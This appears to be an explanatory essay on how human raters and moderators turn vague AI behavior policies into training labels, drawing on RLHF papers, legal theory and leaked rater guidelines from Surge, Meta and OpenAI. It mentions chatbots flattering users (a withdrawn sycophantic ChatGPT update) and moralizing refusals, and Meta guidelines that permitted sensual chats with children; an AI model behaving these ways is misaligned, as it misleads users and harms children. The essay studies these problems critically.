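# How human raters and moderators apply ambiguous behavior policies

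## From a written policy to a training label

A behavior policy is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should respond to users, including which requests to refuse, what tone to take, and what to do when two aims conflict. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. Other policies are internal rulebooks. Developers pay raters (also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers) to apply these policies case by case as they write, rank and score responses, and then train models on the results. Social media moderators similarly decide whether each post breaks the platform's written rules.

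The rules contain words such as "harmful", "judgmental" and "helpful", each of which has several defensible interpretations. A reading is one of these interpretations as someone applies it to actual cases. Two raters using the same rules can adopt different readings without anyone noticing, because they usually submit a number or a choice between two texts, without their reasons.

A chatbot's developer turns the written policy into rater guidelines, the working instructions for one project. A vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters for other companies, gives the guidelines to its raters. A rater applies them to a response and produces a label, which can be a category, a score, or a choice of the better response. The developer then fits a reward model to the labels. This second model predicts which responses raters would prefer, and its scores steer the chatbot's training.

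Suppose a policy contains the rule "refusals should not be judgmental". A user asks a chatbot how to injure a coworker without getting caught, and the chatbot replies, "I can't help with that. Hurting people is wrong." One rater, Ana, calls the reply judgmental, but another, Ben, does not.

### From the policy to the guidelines

The rule in the example comes from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers. The paper separates a content policy, which defines the requests that count as unsafe, from a behavior policy, which sets out how the model should handle each kind of request. Some requests call for a hard refusal, which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. Others, such as a message from someone who wants to harm themselves, call for a softer refusal that acknowledges the person's state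 of mind. The model should comply with a third group of requests, which only look dangerous.

Raters can't score responses with a written policy alone, so researchers have to write rules specific enough that different raters will reach the same judgment. Mu and colleagues give a simplified example that uses a scale from 1 to 7. If the model should refuse a request outright, a short apology with a statement of inability earns a 7. The rater takes off one point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and gives a 1 to any response that contains the forbidden material.

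This step sets the size of the penalty for breaking a rule. The policy forbids judgmental refusals but doesn't specify how bad they are. Under the guidelines, a refusal that moralizes but has no other fault scores 6, well above an answer that helps with the crime. That ordering looks sensible, but someone had to choose it, and a different deduction would change how strongly the same rule influences the model.

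Turning a policy into training labels can also narrow the meaning of a word. Mu and colleagues define judgmental language as language that criticizes the user's request or the user's moral or ethical values, and give the example "That request is reprehensible." Ana and Ben can both read this definition and still disagree. Ana reasons that the user asked how to hurt someone, so a reply that hurting people is wrong criticizes the request. Ben reasons that the reply states a general moral truth and doesn't mention the user. Another example in the paper probably supports Ana's reading more than the definition does. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the models replied that it could not and did not want to provide such information, and offered help with anything that "doesn't threaten people's safety and lives". The researchers labeled this a bad, "judgy" refusal. A rater who had seen that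 example would likely mark down the invented reply too, while a rater who had only the definition could go either way.

Developers decide how much of this detail to include in a public policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for human readers and without every internal policy distinction. It also lists, among the reasons for revising the text, ambiguities where reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the document's first publication, said that OpenAI intended to use it as guidelines for researchers and for the AI trainers who supply human feedback. The public text may therefore be close to what raters work from, or it may be an earlier source from which their instructions are derived.

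### Vendors and raters

Most accounts of the next step come from buyers. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes it as a negotiation in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on training with human feedback. After settling the contract, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The vendor then typically delivers data every week for about six weeks. In the first weeks, the two sides calibrate by adjusting the goals and the method, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of those early batches. An interpretation of the instructions that takes hold during calibration can therefore carry into the later batches, on which the developer relies most.

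*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same step in a smaller project, OpenAI's development of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom they hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling vendor. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they kept the team small so that they could talk to it easily. If Ben had asked in that chat whether a general moral remark counts as judgmental, the answer would have become part of the working rule for everyone who saw it, even though the written policy stayed the same.

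That project had a single contractor label most of the comparisons to save money. When only Ben sees a pair of responses, there is no second label to show that Ana would have chosen the other one, and he might not think to ask.

### Written examples and comparisons

Training uses raters' work in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, raters write the response the model should give, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this when training InstructGPT. Raters also compare several responses to one prompt and say which is better. Comparison is useful, Lambert explains, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.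 The ranked set covered about 33,000 prompts.

The reward model turns those comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*. The training assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot responds to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels). The reward model scores these responses, and training shifts the chatbot toward the kind that scores higher. The raters' judgments therefore affect how the chatbot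 responds in situations that no rater has reviewed.

A ranking records the order of the responses but not the reasons for it. Lambert points out that the winning response only has to be better than the one it was compared with, not correct. A comparison between two moralizing refusals can therefore reward the less preachy one. Mu and colleagues add that comparison data must cover every instruction, in the right balance, for the reward model to learn the intended behavior. A rule that never made the difference between two responses in the data has no effect on the scores, however firmly the policy states it.

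Developers also use labels to evaluate the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate each response for overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer several yes-or-no questions, including whether the response "expresses moral judgment". The contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore compare the same two responses at both stages and correctly prefer a different one each time.

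Current training draws on more sources of data and feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, describes training on examples written by humans or existing models, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether answers are correct, whether users like them and whether they follow the Model Spec. AI graders, language models that apply a written policy in a rater's place, now do some of the rating. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans rather than AI.

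### What each label would teach

Ana and Ben might first be asked to write examples, including the ideal answer to the user who wants to injure a coworker. Ana writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Ben includes the moral sentence in his refusal, since he sees nothing wrong with it. A model trained on many examples like Ben's will tend to attach a moral to its refusals, possibly also when the request concerns drugs or tax, where the user would find the remark much more irritating.

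When Ana and Ben compare the two refusals, Ana prefers the bare one. Ben sees nothing wrong with the one that includes the moral sentence and prefers it because it gives a reason. Ana's choice trains the reward model to score the moral sentence lower, while Ben's trains it to score the sentence higher. Neither choice records whether the rater found the sentence judgmental, and Ana might have picked the bare refusal simply because it was shorter. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes the general point that once a decision is reduced to a single better-or-worse label, nobody can see whether or how the rater weighed one principle against another.

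Suppose 55 of 100 raters side with Ana and 45 with Ben. If the reward model fits this one pair exactly, the gap between the scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2, which accurately reflects the nearly even split. Reinforcement learning then amplifies this small difference. In its basic form, the method of Ouyang and colleagues maximizes the reward minus a constant β times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If β is 0.1, to take an illustrative value, the bare refusal gains a factor of about 7.4 over its rival. A chatbot that began by giving the two equally often would end up giving the bare one about 88% of the time. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and a reward model fits thousands of prompts rather than one. Still, a slim majority among raters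 can become a strong tendency in the chatbot, and a smaller β would make the effect stronger.

Evaluation can hide or exaggerate the difference. If Ben checks a model trained on labels like his, he reports that its refusals are free of judgment, and the developer concludes that the model follows the rule. If Ana checks the same model, she reports many failures, even though the model accurately learned to reproduce Ben's labels.

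### Three sources of disagreement

The remedy for Ana and Ben's disagreement depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement.

One is operational error, where a rater misunderstands the task or does it badly. Their example is a rater who labels the whole exchange instead of only the model's response. Ana may have done this in reaction to a nasty request. The remedy is better training and quality control.

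Policy ambiguity is disagreement caused by wording that can be read in more than one way. Here Ana and Ben both worked carefully but disagreed about whether a general moral statement criticizes the user. The developer should clarify the policy, for instance by adding this case to the guidelines.

In a value disagreement, raters hold different views of what is right or harmful. Ben may understand perfectly well what the policy means and still think a chatbot ought to tell people violence is wrong. Clearer wording won't change his mind. Oesterling and colleagues call instead for deliberation about how to accommodate the different views.

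Ben's label is the same whether he made a mistake, read the rule differently or objected to it. Raters' disagreements are usually settled by majority vote, which doesn't distinguish between these causes. They can also be hard to separate in principle. Oesterling and colleagues discuss a rule that asks for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Its wording is vague, but clarifying it means deciding whose idea of freedom or equality should prevail. The word "judgmental" raises a milder version of the same problem, since deciding whether it applies to Ben's sentence partly means deciding whether a chatbot should moralize at all.

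### The text or the readings

People who work on model training often claim that models learn raters' interpretations of a policy more than the written policy itself. OpenAI researchers have reported trouble of this kind with underspecified instructions. In one sense, the claim is trivially true of the InstructGPT method, which trains the model on prompts, responses and labels but never shows it the instructions. The instructions can affect the model only through how raters interpreted them.

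The size of the effect is harder to establish. Raters might read a policy much as its authors do, in which case learning from the raters amounts to learning the policy. Or their readings might differ from the authors' in scattered ways that cancel out across a large team. The claim matters only if the differences run in a consistent direction, remain after many raters' labels are pooled, and affect how the trained model behaves. It may also hold less well where a developer gives the policy text itself to the model or an AI grader, which OpenAI said in 2024 it would explore. A direct test would keep the policy fixed and change the raters, or keep the raters and change the wording, and then compare the resulting models.

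## Why a written rule does not settle its own application

Lawyers argued about Ana and Ben's problem long before chatbots existed. Judges and officials apply general words to particular cases, and legal theorists disagree about how much of the outcome depends on the words and how much on the person applying them.

### The core and the edge of a word

The standard example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argues that a general word must have a core of standard cases where its meaning is settled, or people could not communicate through rules. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others.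 Someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies to these cases, because logic can't determine whether a toy car is a vehicle, only that the park must exclude it if it is.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general language leaves some cases unsettled. He argued that careful drafting can't remove it, because the people who write rules can't foresee every case and haven't settled what they want in the cases they never imagined. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether children's fun with toy cars is worth some noise. If it hasn't, whoever first applies the ban to a toy car has to decide.

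"That request is reprehensible" is a clear case of "judgmental" language. Ben's sentence, "Hurting people is wrong", is a borderline case because it uses similar moral vocabulary but doesn't mention the user. The researchers who wrote the rule may have had no view about such a sentence until someone asked them. In that case, there is not yet any intention behind the policy for Ben to get right or wrong.

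Hart also describes a bad way to decide borderline cases. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it travels on land, carries a person and moves under its own power) and treats them as the definition. That judge would keep out an electric toy car and let in bicycles, regardless of the rule's purpose. Raters have a good reason to work this way, because features are quick to check. A rater who calls a refusal judgmental whenever it contains the word "wrong" will be fast and consistent, but will also mark down "I may be wrong, but this looks like someone else's password."

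A literal reading can still be a sensible choice. Hart accepts that in criminal law it may be fairer to go by the meaning that first occurs to an ordinary person. The US Supreme Court did so in 1931, when it held that a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover a stolen airplane. But choosing the literal reading is itself a decision about policy, and the meaning of the word "vehicle" does not settle it.

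The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart the same year, thought even the core of a rule's meaning was uncertain. He asked about a military truck in perfect working order that local patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

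A refusal can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to forge a job reference and adds, "If you won't, tell me honestly what you think of the idea." The chatbot declines and says that it thinks the idea is dishonest. The reply criticizes the user's request, so it meets the written definition of judgmental language. But the user asked for the criticism, and if the rule exists to spare people unwanted lectures, marking the reply down doesn't serve that purpose.

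Hart and Fuller would therefore give raters different advice. A rater who follows Hart can apply the words directly in plain cases and save judgment for borderline ones. A rater who follows Fuller always has to keep the rule's purpose in mind, which is possible only if somebody has explained it. Legislatures leave records of their debates that help courts identify a law's purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who train models on written principles supply no such record.

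### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour," from standards, such as "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed." In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that the difference is timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for the officials who judge them later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily work out what it requires. But a rule prohibits some conduct it should allow and allows some it should prohibit. A limit of 55 applies even to an ambulance that may need to go faster, and it permits driving at 55 in thick fog, which is reckless.

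Detailed rules are more worthwhile when raters have many items to label. If researchers spend 100 hours sharpening the guidelines and the new wording saves raters one minute per item, the raters save as much time as the researchers spent after 6,000 items. If an hour of the researchers' time costs five times as much as an hour of a rater's, breaking even takes 30,000 items, which is still fewer than the InstructGPT contractors ranked. A small project on a rare kind of request would never label enough items to break even.

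Real guidelines mix rules and standards. In the OpenAI rubric, taking off one point for each undesirable quality is a rule, and any two raters can do the subtraction. But "judgmental," one of those qualities, is a standard that raters must interpret before they can apply the rule. Ana's 6 and Ben's 7 come from the same formula, so the precise arithmetic can make a score look more settled than it is.

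One problem Kaplow describes mostly does not arise in rating. A driver has to guess what a court will call unreasonable, but a model trained only on labels never has to interpret the guidelines. It matters more whether raters interpret the standard the same way. When a court decides what "unreasonable" means, it usually explains its decision, and in the American system later courts generally have to follow it. A rater who decides what "judgmental" means submits only a number, so the next rater has to interpret the text again.

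### Officials at the front line

The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied the people who apply public rules in person, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that their decisions and working habits in effect become the policy. A legislature can promise help to families in need, but what each family gets is decided by a caseworker with too many families and too little time. The goals are often vague or conflicting, and managers see little of the work. Officials cope by developing routines, sorting people into familiar types and rationing their attention. Lipsky thought the conditions of the job would lead even conscientious people to do this.

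Raters have heavy workloads too. If the InstructGPT contractors shared the ranking evenly, each ranked more than 800 sets of responses. Nobody can reason from first principles about each one. A shortcut such as "moral words count as judgmental" saves effort and is easy to pass on to a colleague.

Lipsky's account of supervision applies only partly to raters. A police officer on patrol works out of the sergeant's sight, whereas a vendor's software can record every label and how long it took. Raters are also often contractors, whom a vendor can drop more easily than a city can dismiss a teacher. So a developer may have much tighter control over raters than Lipsky's managers had over their staff. But it can monitor only the labels, not how raters interpret the rule. A supervisor who checks Ben's scores will find them prompt and consistent, but they would also be prompt and consistent if he had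 misread the rule the same way every time.

Rating lacks the main remedy available in public administration, so the analogy fails there. A family that loses its benefits can usually ask why and can often appeal. Raters normally give no reasons, and nobody outside the project can challenge a label. The labels affect future users of the chatbot, who never see them. Requiring reasons would help less than one might expect. Oesterling and colleagues note that it adds substantially to raters' work, and that the reasons people report often don't match how they actually decided. They make a similar comparison with courts, where higher judges review how lower ones interpret the law, and find no comparable protection in AI training. They mainly mean training in which a model applies the principles, but human raters have no appeal court either.

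A caseworker has full control over her own cases and none over anyone else's, while a rater has a small influence on how the chatbot treats everyone. Lipsky's argument therefore applies best to rating where it concerns habits shared across a workforce.

### What counts as a rater's error

Suppose the researchers learn that Ben has been passing moral sentences like his own, and tell him that they meant to rule these out. Did he make a mistake? The answer depends on what they hired him to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles that raters can play. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

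In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, so they should answer as the designers would. In this role, Ben made an error even if his reading fits the written definition as well as Ana's, and the designers can overrule him without giving his opinion any weight. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened contractors for people whose choices matched their own, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. A careful rater can fail in this role by not knowing what the designers think, so whoever wrote the guidelines shares the blame for such errors.

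Raters can also provide evidence by telling the designers something they didn't know. In that role, a rater who departs from the designers' intent isn't necessarily wrong. A pharmacist asked whether a medication dose is safe is wrong if she misjudges the dose, but if she contradicts the guidelines, she may be correcting them. Similarly, raters asked what a community finds offensive are wrong if they misjudge the community. A rater who honestly reports a minority reaction has done nothing wrong, and a developer who drops her for disagreeing biases its own sample. On this view, if OpenAI wanted to find out whether people feel lectured by a general moral remark, Ben's "no" would be useful information.

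The remaining role Coyne describes for raters is authority. The raters settle the question, and the designers have reason to act on the result because of who the raters are, much as people accept a vote they lost. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this standing. The raters must be a random or representative group from the population, and the designers must have agreed to let them decide. The group resembles a small legislature, and its decision can't be wrong merely because the designers wanted something else. The decision must still be a reasonable view of the concept in question, so the group couldn't declare spelling mistakes harmful. If 55 of 100 such raters side with Ana, Ben has lost a vote but hasn't made an error, and the developer would be at fault if it threw out the result.

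Coyne's roles also affect how disagreements are sorted into operational error, policy ambiguity and value disagreement. Value disagreement is a problem when raters are supposed to reproduce the designers' judgment, but it is the reason for consulting raters who hold authority.

Some instructions ask for raters' own views and others impose the developer's, but many projects never tell raters which to apply. Coyne quotes an InstructGPT instruction that the contractors' job was to ensure that outputs "are helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves this open. One rater could apply what she takes to be company policy while another follows his own conscience, and they would disagree even if they defined "harmless" the same way. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little. That is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and careless work or hard questions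 could produce the same result.

He also warns developers against claiming one role while practicing another. A company might announce that a cross-section of the public shaped its chatbot after removing everyone who disagreed with its staff. The public would then seem partly responsible for results that the company had controlled.

Coyne recommends choosing different raters for different questions. He would leave tone to the designers, collect evidence on factual accuracy and on what communities find offensive, and let a representative group decide how a chatbot should handle political controversy. "Judgmental" falls into more than one of these categories. It is partly a matter of house style, which suggests using extension, and partly a matter of whether users feel condemned, which requires evidence from users. Extension also assumes that the designers broadly agree. If they split the way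 Ana and Ben did, the question of what the designers would say has no answer until one of them decides.

### How much precise guidelines can settle

Rules still decide clear cases. Hart complained that American lawyers were preoccupied with the penumbra of borderline cases, and insisted that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* argues that law can work only because people widely share the ability to recognize instances of general terms. Raters share this ability too, and can label "That request is reprehensible" without discussion.

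A developer can also enlarge the core of plain cases. In Hart's account, these are the familiar cases that recur in similar contexts and on which people already agree. Training can create both the familiarity and the agreement. Researchers could give raters the definition, the bomb refusal that they labeled "judgy", and rulings on 50 phrases common in refusals, and then have them practice until their labels match. Ben's sentence would become a plain case. Refusals are a narrow kind of text and use a lot of stock wording, so a modest number of rulings might cover nearly all of them. A developer can also issue a new ruling the same afternoon a question comes up, which no legislature can do. On this view, disagreement between raters mostly means that the guidelines are unfinished.

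This argument is strong when applied to narrow rules like the one about refusals. It is weaker for "helpful", because users' requests vary so much that few cases recur in the same form. Reinforcement learning can also shift a chatbot away from the phrases on the list and toward new ones that the rulings don't mention. Raters also have to find and remember the ruling that applies, and a rater with 500 rulings may go back to relying on a shortcut.

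Agreement also settles a case only for the people who agree. A team could practice until everyone adopted Ben's reading, and its labels would then be consistent but wrong if the designers wanted extension. A second vendor's team could settle on Ana's reading with equal confidence.

### Words left open on purpose

Drafters sometimes want a vague word. In legislation, according to He et al., vague wording lets drafters who disagree support the same text, because each can read it in their preferred way. It can also adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw.

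Raters need to be able to adapt a rule to the case. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to hurt a stepfather who beats him, and the chatbot declines, adding that what the stepfather did was wrong. A rule against moral statements in refusals would penalize that sentence. A rater told only that refusals should not be "judgmental" can use common sense to see that the sentence supports the user, and not penalize it.

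A developer's staff may have agreed on the word "judgmental" only because each of them meant something different by it. If so, they have no shared intent for raters to carry out. The raters will then decide what the word means, probably without realizing that they are doing so.

Coyne's roles supply another reason for open wording, since a developer can't get independent evidence about harm if it tells raters what to find harmful. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took this approach in early work published in 2022. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. Coyne notes that they also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' own views influence the raters.

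He and colleagues accept that vague standards can be legitimate, but argue that their value depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation, as precedent and review do in courts. For models that apply written principles, their proposals include canons of legal interpretation, the conventions judges use to read statutes. With human raters, a developer could send a sample of items to a second rater, have its researchers reread some labels, and ask raters about surprising ones. The InstructGPT team was small enough to do much of this informally. This is harder when researchers reach raters through a vendor and most items get only one label.

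## What raters are told: published and leaked instructions

Developers rarely publish the instructions their raters work from. The public record consists mainly of an appendix to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Google's manual for people who rate search results, and a few documents that leaked or that vendors left publicly accessible online. These documents range from about one page to more than 200. Their writers used different methods to help raters quickly apply words like "helpful" and "safe".

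### Definitions with examples

OpenAI gave the InstructGPT contractors definitions and examples of helpful, truthful and harmless outputs. Ouyang and colleagues reprint the instructions for the final evaluation. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task, for instance by answering the question the user meant to ask, or by not assuming that "football" means the American game. A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why aliens came to Earth in 1518, the output should point out that there is no evidence they did. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or the institutions people depend on.

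Some of these definitions are easier to apply than others. A rater can check whether a summary contains a detail missing from the original, but "psychological harm" is much harder to check. The rater has to rely on the examples, which change what the definition means. One example rules out sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for, which implies that a gory scene is fine in a horror story the user requested. With only the definition, a rater might mark that scene as harmful. Another example rules out "bad real-world advice", but "bad" is also vague.

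OpenAI's form had contractors record whether a response expresses moral judgment and, separately, whether it encourages or fails to discourage violence. Ben's refusal includes a sentence saying that hurting people is wrong, so it expresses moral judgment. Ana's bare refusal doesn't, but a strict rater could argue that it fails to discourage violence. Contractors could record both answers without contradiction, but they also had to give each response one overall score, and the published instructions contain no formula for weighing one answer against the other.

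Google's search quality rater guidelines are around 180 pages long in recent editions. Google has published the full text since 2015 and dates each revision. The raters work for outside firms, and Google uses their ratings to evaluate changes to its search engine. They rate page quality from "Lowest" to "Highest", and separately rate how well a result serves the person searching, from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets".

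Google asks for higher standards on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, those that could significantly affect someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. That definition could cover almost everything if read broadly, so Google narrows it with a table of clear cases, doubtful cases and cases that fall outside the category. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong, a weather forecast might, and a list of music award winners probably doesn't. The table identifies in advance the kind of borderline cases Hart described. Raters who are still unsure can ask whether a careful person would consult an expert on the topic, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend.

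Google also tells raters to represent people in their own region and set aside their personal opinions. This is close to the role Coyne calls "evidence". The InstructGPT instructions left open whose judgment raters should use.

### Priorities when aims conflict

Raters need more than definitions when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. The InstructGPT instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, with one exception. They tell contractors to choose the more helpful output if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. If two outputs are similarly helpful but have different faults, contractors should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower. If they can't tell which that is, they should rank the two as tied.

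Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. One output gives complete instructions but wrongly claims that the method works on every fabric. The other only suggests a dry cleaner. The first is much more helpful, and laundry is not a high-stakes area, so raters should prefer it if the false claim makes it only "slightly" less truthful. A rater who has ruined a silk shirt might consider the error more serious than that.

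For borderline cases, OpenAI's final guidance was that contractors should choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That choice depends on the contractor's own taste, which the screening test had made likely, but not certain, to match the researchers'.

Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI developers, has posted sample instructions that a client could adapt. They show what one vendor considers normal, though they aren't from a live project. Under the *Example RLHF guidelines*, raters rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and write out their reasons, including any tradeoffs. In the example, response A is more accurate than response B, but A could be considered somewhat harmful and B is less so. The rater should mention this tradeoff when ranking A above B.

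A careful rater could apply "in that order" in two ways. The order might be strict, so that the more helpful response always wins and harmlessness counts only when two responses are equally helpful and accurate. Or it might indicate rough importance, so that a serious harm can outweigh a small advantage in helpfulness.

A user might ask for a cutting reply to a sister who has just left rehab. One response is witty and cruel about the addiction, and the other is firm but milder. Neither makes a factual claim, and the cruel reply follows the user's instructions more closely, so it wins under the strict order. A rater who weighs the aims would probably prefer the milder one. Mercor's example fits both readings. A ranks above B under the strict order because accuracy comes before harmlessness, and it can also win when a rater weighs the aims, because the harm is only "somewhat" serious. The word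 "tradeoff" favors weighing, since a strict order allows no tradeoffs. Still, the list comes first in the instructions, and a hurried rater may stop there.

Mercor's raters would at least have to explain their ratings. If Ana wrote that the cruel reply could hurt the sister and Ben wrote that helpfulness comes first, a reviewer reading both would see where they disagreed.

### Pairs of allowed and forbidden answers

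Other documents teach raters mainly by example. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document titled "Updated Safety Guidance", which the data-labeling company Surge AI left open to anyone with the link. Surge, whose clients include Google and OpenAI, hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. The document's subjects include medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence.

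Surge told its workers that the chatbot must never give medical advice and should instead use a stock sentence referring the user to a healthcare professional. On many other subjects, it gave them pairs of similar requests, one the chatbot should refuse and one it could answer. The chatbot should refuse "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" with a general explanation. It can't give instructions for making a 3D gun, but it can describe how guns are manufactured. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that gay people push an agenda on everyone else, but it can tell a joke about gay people that isn't insulting.

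Raters can learn a pair like this quickly because the prompts differ so little, but they may learn the wrong difference. In the office example, one prompt uses "I" and the other "people", but the permitted answer is also vaguer than the forbidden one would be. A rater who relies on the pronoun would accept a detailed burglary manual as long as the user had asked how "people" do it, while one who looks at the level of detail would reject it. The joke about gay people is a better guide because Surge explained that the user may simply want inoffensive humor, which gives raters a purpose to apply to the next joke.

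One of Surge's broader rules bars chatbots from encouraging anything illegal. Futurism points out that this is difficult to apply because laws vary between countries and data labelers work in many of them. Two conscientious raters could give opposite labels to the same advice on buying cannabis, each correctly applying the law where they live.

Surge also adjusted how strict raters should be. The introduction explains that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. Surge told raters who marked something unsafe although they personally thought it was fine, "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Inc. quotes no corresponding advice for raters who let through something they personally considered unsafe. If a whole team follows this instruction, its doubtful cases will mostly shift toward permissive labels, and adding more raters would not cancel this out. The shift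 shows how strongly one sentence might steer borderline labels, but not that raters departed from the policy, since Surge evidently wanted it.

Scale AI, Surge's larger competitor, had made the same mistake a few months earlier. Business Insider found that outsiders could open Scale's project files for clients, including Meta, and Inc. reports that Scale then began to restrict access. According to Business Insider, the Meta files included links to recorded examples of good and bad speech, for a project to make a voice assistant more expressive. Raters can learn how much enthusiasm is too much more easily from recordings than from a written definition, at least for voices similar to the ones recorded.

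Meta's own rules caused much more controversy. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) describes "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, found that the document allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

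The document treated "acceptable" as a minimum standard, cautioning that the outputs it permitted were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. A rater checking for violations would pass any response that met this minimum, but might still choose a different one in a comparison. This could explain some of the odder permissions, which mark the limit of what was allowed rather than describe how Meta wanted its chatbots to talk. It does not explain the passage on children, which many readers would put far below any reasonable minimum.

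Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the parts that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A spokesperson called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited sexualized content about children. If that is right, contractors who worked from the document had a general rule and examples that contradicted it. Most would probably have followed the examples, because matching a response to an example is easier than working out what a rule implies.

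Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that some of the permissions puzzled her, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling content and producing it itself. A social media company may have reasons to tolerate offensive posts that don't apply when its own chatbot writes the text. A rater who used to work as a moderator might miss that difference and judge the chatbot by the standard for user posts.

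### Project Lily

The fullest account of current instructions is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the technology news site 404 Media. Joseph Cox saw instruction guides, chat channels, the rating system and actual prompts from an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations.

In each task, the contractor reads a user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of that user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT, and summarizes what the user is asking for. The contractor then rates and critiques several responses. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the ratings run from 1 to 7.

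The written summary is a sensible precaution. If Ana scores a response 6 and Ben scores it 3, their summaries might show that they understood the user's request differently. Contractors may also have less context than the chatbot did, because OpenAI first uses a filter to try to remove personal information from the conversations, and it acknowledges that the filter sometimes removes too much. But two contractors can agree about the user's request and still disagree about the guide, and reading their critiques may reveal this.

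One guide describes an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also look for specific faults. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter users less and to use fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists patronizing tones as another fault. It also describes a rule against claiming human experience, under which ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

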